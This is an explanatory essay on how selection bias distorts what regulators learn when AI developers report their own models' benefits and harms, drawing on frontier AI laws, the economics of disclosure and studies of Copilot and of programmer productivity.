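# Selection bias when AI developers report their own benefits and harms

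## What regulators learn from AI developers, and how

Selection bias is error that arises when the cases someone sees differ systematically from the cases that exist. Medicine has struggled with it for decades, because drug makers could choose which trials to publish. It now matters for AI regulation too, because governments learn much of what they know about the most capable AI models from the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies decide what to measure and which results to publish. Within legal limits, they also decide which events to treat as incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or behaved dangerously.

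A regulator deciding whether to relax or tighten a rule needs to know how much good and how much harm the systems under that rule do. If the rule delays each new model by three months for testing, for example, the regulator has to weigh three months of lost benefit to users against the harm the testing prevents. It can't observe either one directly. According to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, and the most serious risks often appear only then. The brief compares this to social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers were largely unaware of the risks until a crisis forced them to react.

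### Two cafés and an inspector

In a simple example of how this error arises, two cafés each keep a complaints book, and 2% of meals at each café make the customer ill. The first café serves 2,000 meals a month, so 40 people fall ill, but its book is behind the counter and only 4 of them ask for it to complain. The second serves 500 meals, so 10 people fall ill, and 8 of them complain because its book lies open by the door. A health inspector who compares the books finds twice as many complaints at the second café. If she sensibly divides by the number of meals, she gets 0.2% for the first and 1.6% for the second, an eightfold difference even though the illness rates are the same.

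The number of meals is the denominator, the amount of use or exposure by which one divides a count to get a rate. The one in ten and the eight in ten are reporting probabilities. A reporting probability is the chance that an event of a given kind ends up in the evidence a regulator sees. The expected number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = exposure × rate of harm × reporting probability

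A regulator who knows how many harms were reported and how much an AI system was used can calculate only the product of the rate of harm and the share of harms that get reported. A low figure may mean that the system rarely causes harm or that people can't find where to report it.

Reporting probability also differs between kinds of harm. A restaurant customer served cold soup complains on the spot, while one with food poisoning falls ill only after going home. The restaurant's complaint book therefore overrepresents cold soup relative to food poisoning. Another year of entries would make an inspector's estimates more precise but would not correct this bias.

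A self-report is information about an AI system that the company building it produces and then submits or publishes, whether by choice or under a legal duty. It is like a restaurant owner copying out the restaurant's records and sending them to an inspector. The owner might enclose a few letters from delighted regulars. Even if the letters were genuine, the inspector would learn very little from them about the average lunch.

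If a developer runs twelve safety tests on a model and publishes only the eight that went well, all eight results can be accurate, but a reader who assumes those were the only tests will still come away with a false belief about the model. Selective reporting can also be unintentional. A research team that rechecks surprising bad results for bugs, but not pleasing ones, will publish flattering numbers in good faith. Checking whether each published statement is true cannot detect selective reporting, because the error lies in what is missing.

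### What the law makes developers report

Three American states and the European Union now require some of this reporting. The state laws follow a shared template. They apply to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They mainly address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

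California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new model. They must also report the most serious events, which the law calls "critical safety incidents", within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day with the same deadline. From 2028, it will also require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act requires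 providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

In December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in force. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce its RAISE Act, and large developers must register with the state by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

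These laws address false statements more easily than selective reporting. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen's summary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same ban but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Because "misleading" is broader than "false", the ban could plausibly cover a published summary that omits the one test that mattered. It is harder to see how it would cover a test about which the company made no statement. California's law also does not specify in advance what a developer should test. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage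 catastrophic risks.

### The channels

The best-known channel is the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. System cards began as a voluntary practice and are now partly a legal one. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) explains that a developer may publish what SB 53 requires inside a larger document such as a system card. Under Illinois's version of the law, every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the company's website and a contact method. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies choose what else to include, and this voluntary material usually makes up most of a system card.

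Companies also publish studies of their products' benefits, such as hours saved at work or gains in test scores. None of the three state laws requires this. A regulator weighing benefits against harms is therefore comparing evidence of harm, some of which companies must disclose, with evidence of benefit that companies release only when they are comfortable with the results.

Companies do publish some bad news about their own models. When the academics advising California argued in June 2025 that the risks from frontier models had grown, they took much of their evidence from the developers' own documents. Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude 3.7 a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons. Google had disclosed in its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.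 These disclosures were uncomfortable, but they also described how powerful the products were, which a company may not entirely want to hide. They are therefore weak evidence that a company would publish an embarrassing failure.

Incident reports are the second channel, and on paper they leave the developer less discretion. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the state's reporting mechanism to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Illinois requires the same four items. Neither list includes how many people were using the model, or for how long, so the required information isn't enough to calculate an incident rate. Members of the public can also file reports, but in both states the agency must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review the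 others. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Outsiders will get only anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the legal definitions of an incident are narrow, most everyday harms are never reported through this channel.

Regulators also learn about models that the public has not seen. Developers use their newest systems internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them. California's emergency services office, Cal OES, receives periodic confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that internal use, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York and Illinois will require these summaries every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. The information is valuable because outsiders could not gather it themselves, but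 this also makes it hard for them to check, and officials are reading the company's summary of its own assessment.

Two public incident databases, the nonprofit-run AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, rely heavily on news coverage. Journalists and editors, rather than developers, in effect decide what goes into them, which introduces a different selection bias. A chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice makes the news, but a model that slightly misjudges thousands of insurance claims probably does not, because none of the people affected can see the pattern. News stories also rarely include how often a system was used, which regulators would need to estimate its rate of harm.

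### "Trust but verify"

The state laws rest on an explicit theory of how far to rely on companies. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that would have required annual independent audits. He asked three academic leaders for advice on an alternative. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". Under this approach, government should build on the industry's expertise by requiring companies to publish information about their systems, and should also have the claims checked independently through third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harms after release.

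Bommasani and colleagues drew their reasons largely from history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research into their products. Oil companies documented the risks of climate change internally, and misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. But the comparison applies to any industry that knows more than its regulator and has a stake in the regulator's decision, whatever its motives.

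The other half of the theory is the evidence dilemma, a term from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) apply it to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They write that because AI changes so fast, acting early risks entrenching policies that do not work, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. On their account, SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get the power to verify what companies tell them.

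Whether that works depends on what evidence the law produces. If the new reports have the same selection bias as the old ones, lawmakers will become more confident without becoming more accurate. Verification is also the less developed part of "trust but verify". SB 53 passed without the audits that SB 1047 had contained, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

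### Why rely on developers at all

There is nonetheless a good case for self-reporting, and a regulator that refused to use it would know much less. Developers employ many of the people who understand how these models work and how they fail. The Carnegie study's own list of contributors gives a sense of the pull: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers is now at OpenAI. (Another contributor went to Cal OES, so the traffic is not all one way.)

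Developers also have access that nobody else has. They can examine a model before release, search the logs of its use, and watch what it does inside the company. They also know, or could count, how many conversations it has had. An outside researcher with an ordinary account can find failures, sometimes alarming ones, but cannot tell whether a failure happens once in a hundred conversations or once in ten million.

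Reporting by developers can also save time, since a company can know about a dangerous malfunction within hours, while a state agency might take months to discover it independently. Similarly, if a rule specifies particular tests, they can be obsolete before the rule takes effect. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally sympathetic to business, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

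Purely voluntary reporting has already shown its limits. The major developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, but Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which hosts the state's reporting portal, states that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently enough to protect the public. Expertise, access and speed are reasons for developers to do the measuring, but much weaker reasons for letting them choose which measurements anyone else sees. The oil companies' internal work on climate change was useful evidence, and the public would have been better off with more of it.

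## Why companies withhold bad results, and when silence gives them away

In the early 1980s, economists worked out conditions under which a company gains nothing by withholding a bad result, even when it has no duty to publish. If readers know that the company has a result, and can trust whatever it does publish, they will take silence as a sign of the worst possible news. Firms therefore disclose even poor results, an outcome economists call unraveling. If this held for AI developers, a regulator would need little beyond a law against lying. But developers meet the conditions for only some kinds of evidence.

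### How silence unravels

Suppose many developers each have one safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every developer wants readers to think its score is high. It can publish the score or say nothing, but it can't lie.

At first nobody publishes, so a reader's best guess about any developer is the average, 50. Developers with scores above 50 are underrated, so they publish. The remaining developers' scores run from 0 to 50 and average 25. A developer with a score of 40 benefited from silence when readers assumed 50, but is underrated now that they assume 25, so it publishes too. The average among those still silent drops to 12.5, then to about 6, and is below 1 after six rounds. Only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. The rounds needn't actually happen in sequence, because a reader who follows the logic will assume the worst about silent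 developers from the start.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. If the label gives no number, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six. The argument doesn't require competition between sellers. Grossman was most interested in a monopolist with a new product, which is roughly the position of a developer whose latest model has no close equivalent. Under his assumptions, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a ban on lying, because the seller already tells buyers everything.

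Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game. One of his examples has a regulated firm and its regulator as the players. The firm's statements can be vague but must be true. The regulator responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes the least favorable facts consistent with each statement. If a developer states in a system card that a model stayed below a danger threshold, a reader this skeptical assumes that it stayed only just below.

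Milgrom stated that silence reveals bad results only if readers can detect withholding, which amounts to verifying the claim "I have reported everything I know." If a developer runs twelve tests and publishes eight, readers who know there were twelve can assume that the other four went no better than the worst of the eight. Without that knowledge, they can infer little from the omission. Milgrom also showed that when a reader can absorb only a limited number of facts, the seller reports the most favorable ones. This could apply to system cards that run to hundreds of pages.

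### When nobody knows whether there is a result

Milgrom mentioned, but did not pursue, a version in which the reader can't tell how much the seller knows. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up a similar problem. He asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without helping a competitor. In his model, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, explains why this stops the unraveling. Companies with nothing to report are average on the whole, so a company with a bad result can seem better than it is by staying silent like them.

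The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that a company has evidence of its own quality. Suppose that companies with evidence stay silent when their quality is below some threshold t. A share 1 − p of all companies then has no evidence, with an average quality of 1/2. Another share, pt, has evidence and hides it, with an average quality of t/2. The average quality of all silent companies is

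[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way. If it publishes, readers credit it with t, and if it stays silent, they credit it with the average above. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The table shows the solution for three values of p. The true average quality is 0.5 in every row.

| Chance that a company has evidence (p) | Threshold for publishing (t) | Average of published results | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
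|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 90% |

When half of companies have evidence, those in the bottom 41% withhold it. Readers then treat a silent company with a quality of 0.05 as if its quality were 0.41. They can't fairly accuse it of hiding bad results, because about seven in ten silent companies have no evidence to report. When 90% of companies have evidence, those that have it are less likely to withhold it, and silence is a much stronger sign of a bad result. Even at 99%, companies still withhold the worst results, which are the ones a regulator most needs.

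All of this assumes perfectly rational readers, who are right about silent companies on average but can't tell which ones are dangerous. A reader who averages the published results does worse, overestimating quality by 0.21 in the first row.

For AI developers, p varies widely with the kind of harm. Several have published tests of whether their models help with cyberattacks or weapons. If one of them released a major new model and reported nothing on either subject, readers would reasonably assume that it had results and didn't like them. Smith makes the same point about earnings forecasts, asking how a firm could lack useful information about its own earnings. Readers have much less reason to assume that a developer has measured how often its model gives bad advice about a lease, or whether heavy users become lonelier, so silence on those subjects does very little to make them suspect bad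 results.

A company can also lower p by not collecting data. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) suggest that sellers may avoid gathering data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. A developer that never studies a harm can truthfully say it has no results to withhold. It therefore helps if outsiders know that a test took place, even before they see the result, because this raises p and makes silence harder to explain.

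Smith shows that if quality follows a bell curve, the chance that a company discloses doesn't depend on how good readers already expect it to be. Readers expect more from a company they think is careful, so results that would look fine from a competitor look disappointing from it. At least in this model, a regulator can't infer from a developer's good reputation that it is publishing a larger share of what it knows.

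### When publishing is costly

A company that publishes a result may also have to pay for verification, reveal methods to competitors or risk giving a plaintiff's lawyer something to quote. In a model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia (1983), every company has evidence but pays a fixed cost c to disclose it. If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and companies below a threshold t stay silent, the silent companies average t/2. A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing, which gets it t − c, so t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 silences the bottom fifth of companies, a cost of 0.25 silences the bottom half, and at 0.5 or more nobody publishes. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes Verrecchia's later result that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it hurts the company more. The results of noisy safety tests are therefore easier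 to withhold than those of precise ones.

The newest theory, *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), combines the two explanations by giving each company a private cost of disclosure that outsiders can only guess at. If the cost is the same for every company, the model reduces to Verrecchia's. If each company's cost is either zero or infinite, it reduces to Dye's, because having no evidence has the same effect as facing an infinite cost of disclosing it. In cases between these two, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or a decent one that would be costly to disclose, for example because of legal risk.

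Bertomeu and colleagues also show that disclosure costs don't always stop unraveling, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so alarming that companies will disclose despite the cost. This might apply to catastrophic AI risks, if readers do fear the worst when a company reports nothing.

They also fitted the model to earnings forecasts by company managers and found a substantial number that were bad news, which the older models rule out. According to Smith, managers might volunteer bad news because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if the news comes out late. So companies don't publish only what flatters them. But earnings are a special case, because the true figure comes out within months whatever the manager does, and nothing similar forces a developer to release an unpublished safety test.

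Companies can also point to the drawbacks of disclosure to justify omitting a result they are really withholding because it is bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how outside evaluators who review a developer could publish their findings. It cites a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a developer could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material from the evaluators' report, but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavorable. This is the right distinction, though a developer could still remove many unfavorable findings as "commercially sensitive", since embarrassing findings usually are.

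Developers can also stay silent about good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) argue that boasting can backfire, because the people most eager to announce a piece of good news are the weakest of those who have it. They tested this by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr." or "Professor" in recorded phone greetings and on course outlines. A leading developer might likewise leave out a basic test that any competent model passes. A regulator who counted the omission as a failure would be wrong, which is another reason silence is hard to use as evidence.

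### Readers who don't suspect enough

Unraveling also fails if readers are too trusting, and there is good experimental evidence that they are. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) uses a laboratory game designed to match the original theory as closely as possible. The detailed figures come from a 2018 revision of their 2015 working paper.

The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs. In each round a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it only to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number truthfully or skip, and then the other player, the receiver, guessed it. Receivers earned more the closer they came, while senders earned more the higher the guess. Senders paid nothing to report or hide the number, and everyone knew that the sender had seen it, so neither Verrecchia's explanation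 nor Dye's could apply. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and every receiver who gets no report should guess 1.

Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but they reported 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s 11% of the time. Hiding a 2 was profitable because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when they saw a blank. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, the hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and receivers guessed 3.4.

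After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked the players what they thought the others had done. Senders predicted receivers' guesses quite accurately. Receivers knew that senders hid their 1s, but they thought senders had reported only 27% to 32% of their 2s, and they also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. They therefore overestimated the chance that a blank was a middling number. Some players took both roles in turn, and many who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders still guessed too high as receivers when they saw a blank.

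Raising the stakes didn't help receivers, who lost about the same share of their possible earnings in an extra task with payoffs ten times as high. Near the end, some players saw a table of how often senders had reported each number, but that didn't help either. Telling players the true number after every round did help. Their average guess for a blank fell to 1.9, and the overestimate had almost disappeared in the last 15 rounds.

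The players were students playing for about $27, not regulators, and Jin and colleagues warn that the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. They also describe earlier auction experiments in which disclosure did unravel, perhaps because buyers were competing with each other. Professional skeptics with time to think might also do better. But prompt feedback about what had been withheld corrected the players' error, and regulators don't get that feedback. An official who reads a system card doesn't find out right away what the company left out, and may never find out. The same problem occurs outside the laboratory. Film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release, and according to research that Jin and colleagues cite, audiences don't fully allow for it.

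Officials who suspect that a company's silence hides a bad result may also be legally unable to act on that suspicion. A moviegoer who assumes the worst about an unreviewed film can stay home. An agency that restricted a product because its maker had not published a test would probably have to defend the decision in court, where the assumption that the company would have published a good result is weak evidence.

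### How the ratio of benefits to harms goes wrong

These incentives make some kinds of result much likelier than others to reach a regulator, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. As with the cafés, reports are the product of exposure, rate and reporting probability. If the same use of a system produces both its benefits and its harms, exposure cancels when one divides one count by the other. What remains is

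observed benefit-to-harm ratio = true ratio × (reporting probability of benefits ÷ reporting probability of harms)

Suppose a system produces 100 benefits and 100 harms of similar size. If 80% of the benefits and 10% of the harms are reported, the record contains 80 benefits and 10 harms. The system then appears to do eight times as much good as harm, when it actually does equal amounts of each. Better usage data would not fix this, because usage cancels out of the formula.

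To correct the error, a regulator would have to know the reporting probabilities, which are usually guesses. Suppose the regulator has the same eight-to-one record and is confident that 80% of benefits get reported. The system does twice as much harm as good if 5% of harms get reported, but four times as much good as harm if 40% do. The record fits both possibilities equally well, even though they call for opposite decisions.

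The formula also penalizes candor. If the developer sets up a better complaints channel and the probability that a harm is reported rises from 10% to 20%, its ratio falls from 8:1 to 4:1, even though nobody is worse off. A company that foresees this has a reason not to build the channel, unless the rules make reporting worthwhile.

### Why a developer might advertise danger

AI developers often announce that their own models are dangerous. An explanation of what they withhold should also explain these announcements, but the explanation so far assumes that companies want to look safe.

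On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". He was not a neutral observer, but he had a point, because a warning that a model can break into important software is also evidence to customers and investors that the company has built a remarkable model.

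Developers might publicize danger for less commercial reasons too. A company might admit problems now so that people believe it the next time it reports that a model is safe. It might want rules that suit it, such as testing requirements that it already meets and competitors don't. Some of this follows from the unraveling argument, because companies that expect to compare well gain from making everyone disclose. Or the company may have found something dangerous and want people to fix it.

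However, competitors also read these warnings. Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves. But advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often, so a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, which means the most important warnings are more likely to be withheld.

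The result holds only if the rival has a realistic chance of catching up. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, a warning would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would be more eager to publish than less advanced ones. The percentages come from numbers Ding chose for illustration. Public records can't show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's schedule, but there is some evidence that rivals react to signs of progress. OpenAI has reported that it started working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

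Ding's model also helps to judge when a warning does good. If a laboratory's only gain from warning people is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to warn despite the disadvantages to itself is a sign that the warning reduces risk overall. Publicity or a subsidy weakens that inference, because the laboratory may be warning people to get the reward. In the numerical example, a modest reward leads to useful warnings, but a large one causes so much racing that an accident becomes more likely than if nobody had warned at all. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better. The chance that a public warning sets off a race falls from 61% to 8%, and more laboratories of both kinds report their findings.

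### Telling the motives apart

A developer can overstate some dangers while hiding other harms. It may have an incentive to publicize dramatic capabilities, which make good announcements, and to keep quiet about a steady rate of bad medical advice. If both incentives are at work, the public record will exaggerate the dangers models could pose and understate the harm they are already doing to ordinary users. These errors wouldn't cancel out, because they would affect different rules.

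Different motives leave different evidence. If a company publicizes danger mainly to advertise, its bad news should be about how powerful its models are and hardly ever about their incompetence. The news should tend to come out near product launches or fundraising, and outside testers given the same model should often find it less dangerous than the company said. A company that wants to influence legislation would probably time its warnings to the legislative calendar and propose a remedy that would burden its competitors more than itself. The state laws passed so far don't fit that explanation well, since they put the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

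Candor is harder to fake over a long period, so the best evidence of it would be a long record of publishing dull, embarrassing failures that nobody outside the company would have discovered, including some that made the product look worse without making it look more powerful. One such disclosure proves little, because it may be a way to gain trust while giving up little.

Concealment is the hardest motive to test from outside because companies withhold the evidence for it. Ding suggests comparing voluntary public warnings with the confidential evaluation records that companies must give to an oversight body or outside evaluator. If the confidential results are systematically worse than the published ones, companies are hiding bad news. If they are systematically more advanced, fear of rivals is the likelier explanation. Another check is to see which results appear only after reporting becomes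 compulsory, since those are the ones companies had been leaving out. This works only if companies keep running the same tests, and a developer that knows it must hand over every result may run fewer.

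## How reported benefits come out too large

Anyone who measures the benefit of an AI product has to choose whom to study, what to measure, what to compare it with, how long to run the study and whether to publish the result. A company that wants a large figure can get one through these choices without writing anything false. Researchers with nothing to sell can also get a large figure, because the cheapest method is to ask people who use the product, and those who like it are probably more willing to answer.

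### Twenty-six minutes a day

From September to December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Microsoft has publicized the result as Copilot saving each person nearly two weeks a year.

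The 26-minute figure comes from a single survey question. Participants chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the evaluators averaged the midpoints, counting anything over an hour as 60 minutes. They disclosed that the savings were self-reported, and they had no comparison group.

About 7,100 people answered, a little over a third of those with licences. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while usage data show that about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. The survey therefore underrepresents people who got little out of the tool. If everyone who didn't answer saved no time, the average across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, but even if they saved 9 minutes each, the average would be only 15 minutes.

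One department in the trial, the Department for Business and Trade, collected more detail for *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Users spent a week recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. The table shows the average hours saved per task for a selection of tasks.

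| Task | Users' estimates | Counting unused output as a loss | Also counting tasks done only because of Copilot as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

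The average saving, weighted by how often each task appears in the diaries, falls from just over an hour to a little under half an hour. The last adjustment is harsh, since a task that someone does only because Copilot makes it easy may still be worth doing. But a vendor could honestly quote the first column, and few readers would think to ask for the third.

The department also timed 11 people on set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. The Copilot users summarized reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and did it better. They also made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for people without Copilot. If the department had measured only speed, it would have counted the slides as a success. With so few people, these results are more like anecdotes than estimates. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had made anyone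 more productive, but it hadn't collected much data on this.

A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. After adjusting for their jobs and their keenness on AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The earlier evaluation that found 26 minutes covered different staff and asked different questions, so the better method may not explain the lower figure. The department also gave out licences first come, first served and had no measurements from before the trial, so the users may have been keen, well-organized people who were already quicker than their colleagues.

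The evaluators in all three cases worked for the customer, not for Microsoft, so sponsorship can't explain these weaknesses. But a company that can choose among published figures has little reason to quote the smaller ones.

### Felt and measured gains

Estimating time saved requires imagining how long the same work would have taken without the tool. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how well people do this. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor,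 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time on the tasks by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside economists and machine learning experts were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers forecast the times for individual tasks fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times both with and without AI, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they could easily have mistaken that for speed. The programmers also spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, and they accepted less than 44% of the code it generated.

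METR's trial also shows that the measured benefit of AI depends heavily on what is counted. Earlier workplace studies counted lines of code, code submissions or completed pieces of work, and found increases of 14% to 51%. In the trial, programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. By that measure, AI would have seemed to make them much more productive, even though it slowed them down on the same tasks.

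The choice of task matters too. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Several of them worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. They asked programmers to write a basic web server as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that most programming is very different from this task, and that the training data for an AI model probably included many similar servers. Their own setting favors a smaller benefit, because programmers who know a huge codebase intimately have less to gain from help, and they warn against generalizing from it.

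The 19% slowdown from METR's first study is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut completion times by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first study and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals ranged from a substantial time saving to a 9% slowdown.

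METR thinks these figures are probably too low because of selection. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection worse. The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, the opposite of the British surveys. Since selection can bias figures in either direction, a regulator can't correct for it simply by lowering every benefit figure.

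### Faster at what?

Even an accurate estimate of speed can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

Reported benefits can be too large even when no one exaggerates. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 30 of them on an analysis that AI doesn't speed up, and 10 on interactive charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 120 hours, so she is right to say she works three times as fast. But without AI she would never have spent 90 hours on charts. If the charts add little to the project, AI has barely changed the value of her week.

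METR doubts that even the value figures are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the increase.

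AI companies have relied on small surveys when reporting about themselves. According to METR, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 drew on surveys of fewer than 20 people, and its card for Claude Mythos reported a 130-person poll on Slack. The respondents in such polls are employees estimating the value of their employer's product. They are also skilled users who get the newest models first, so their gains may be real but not typical of other users.

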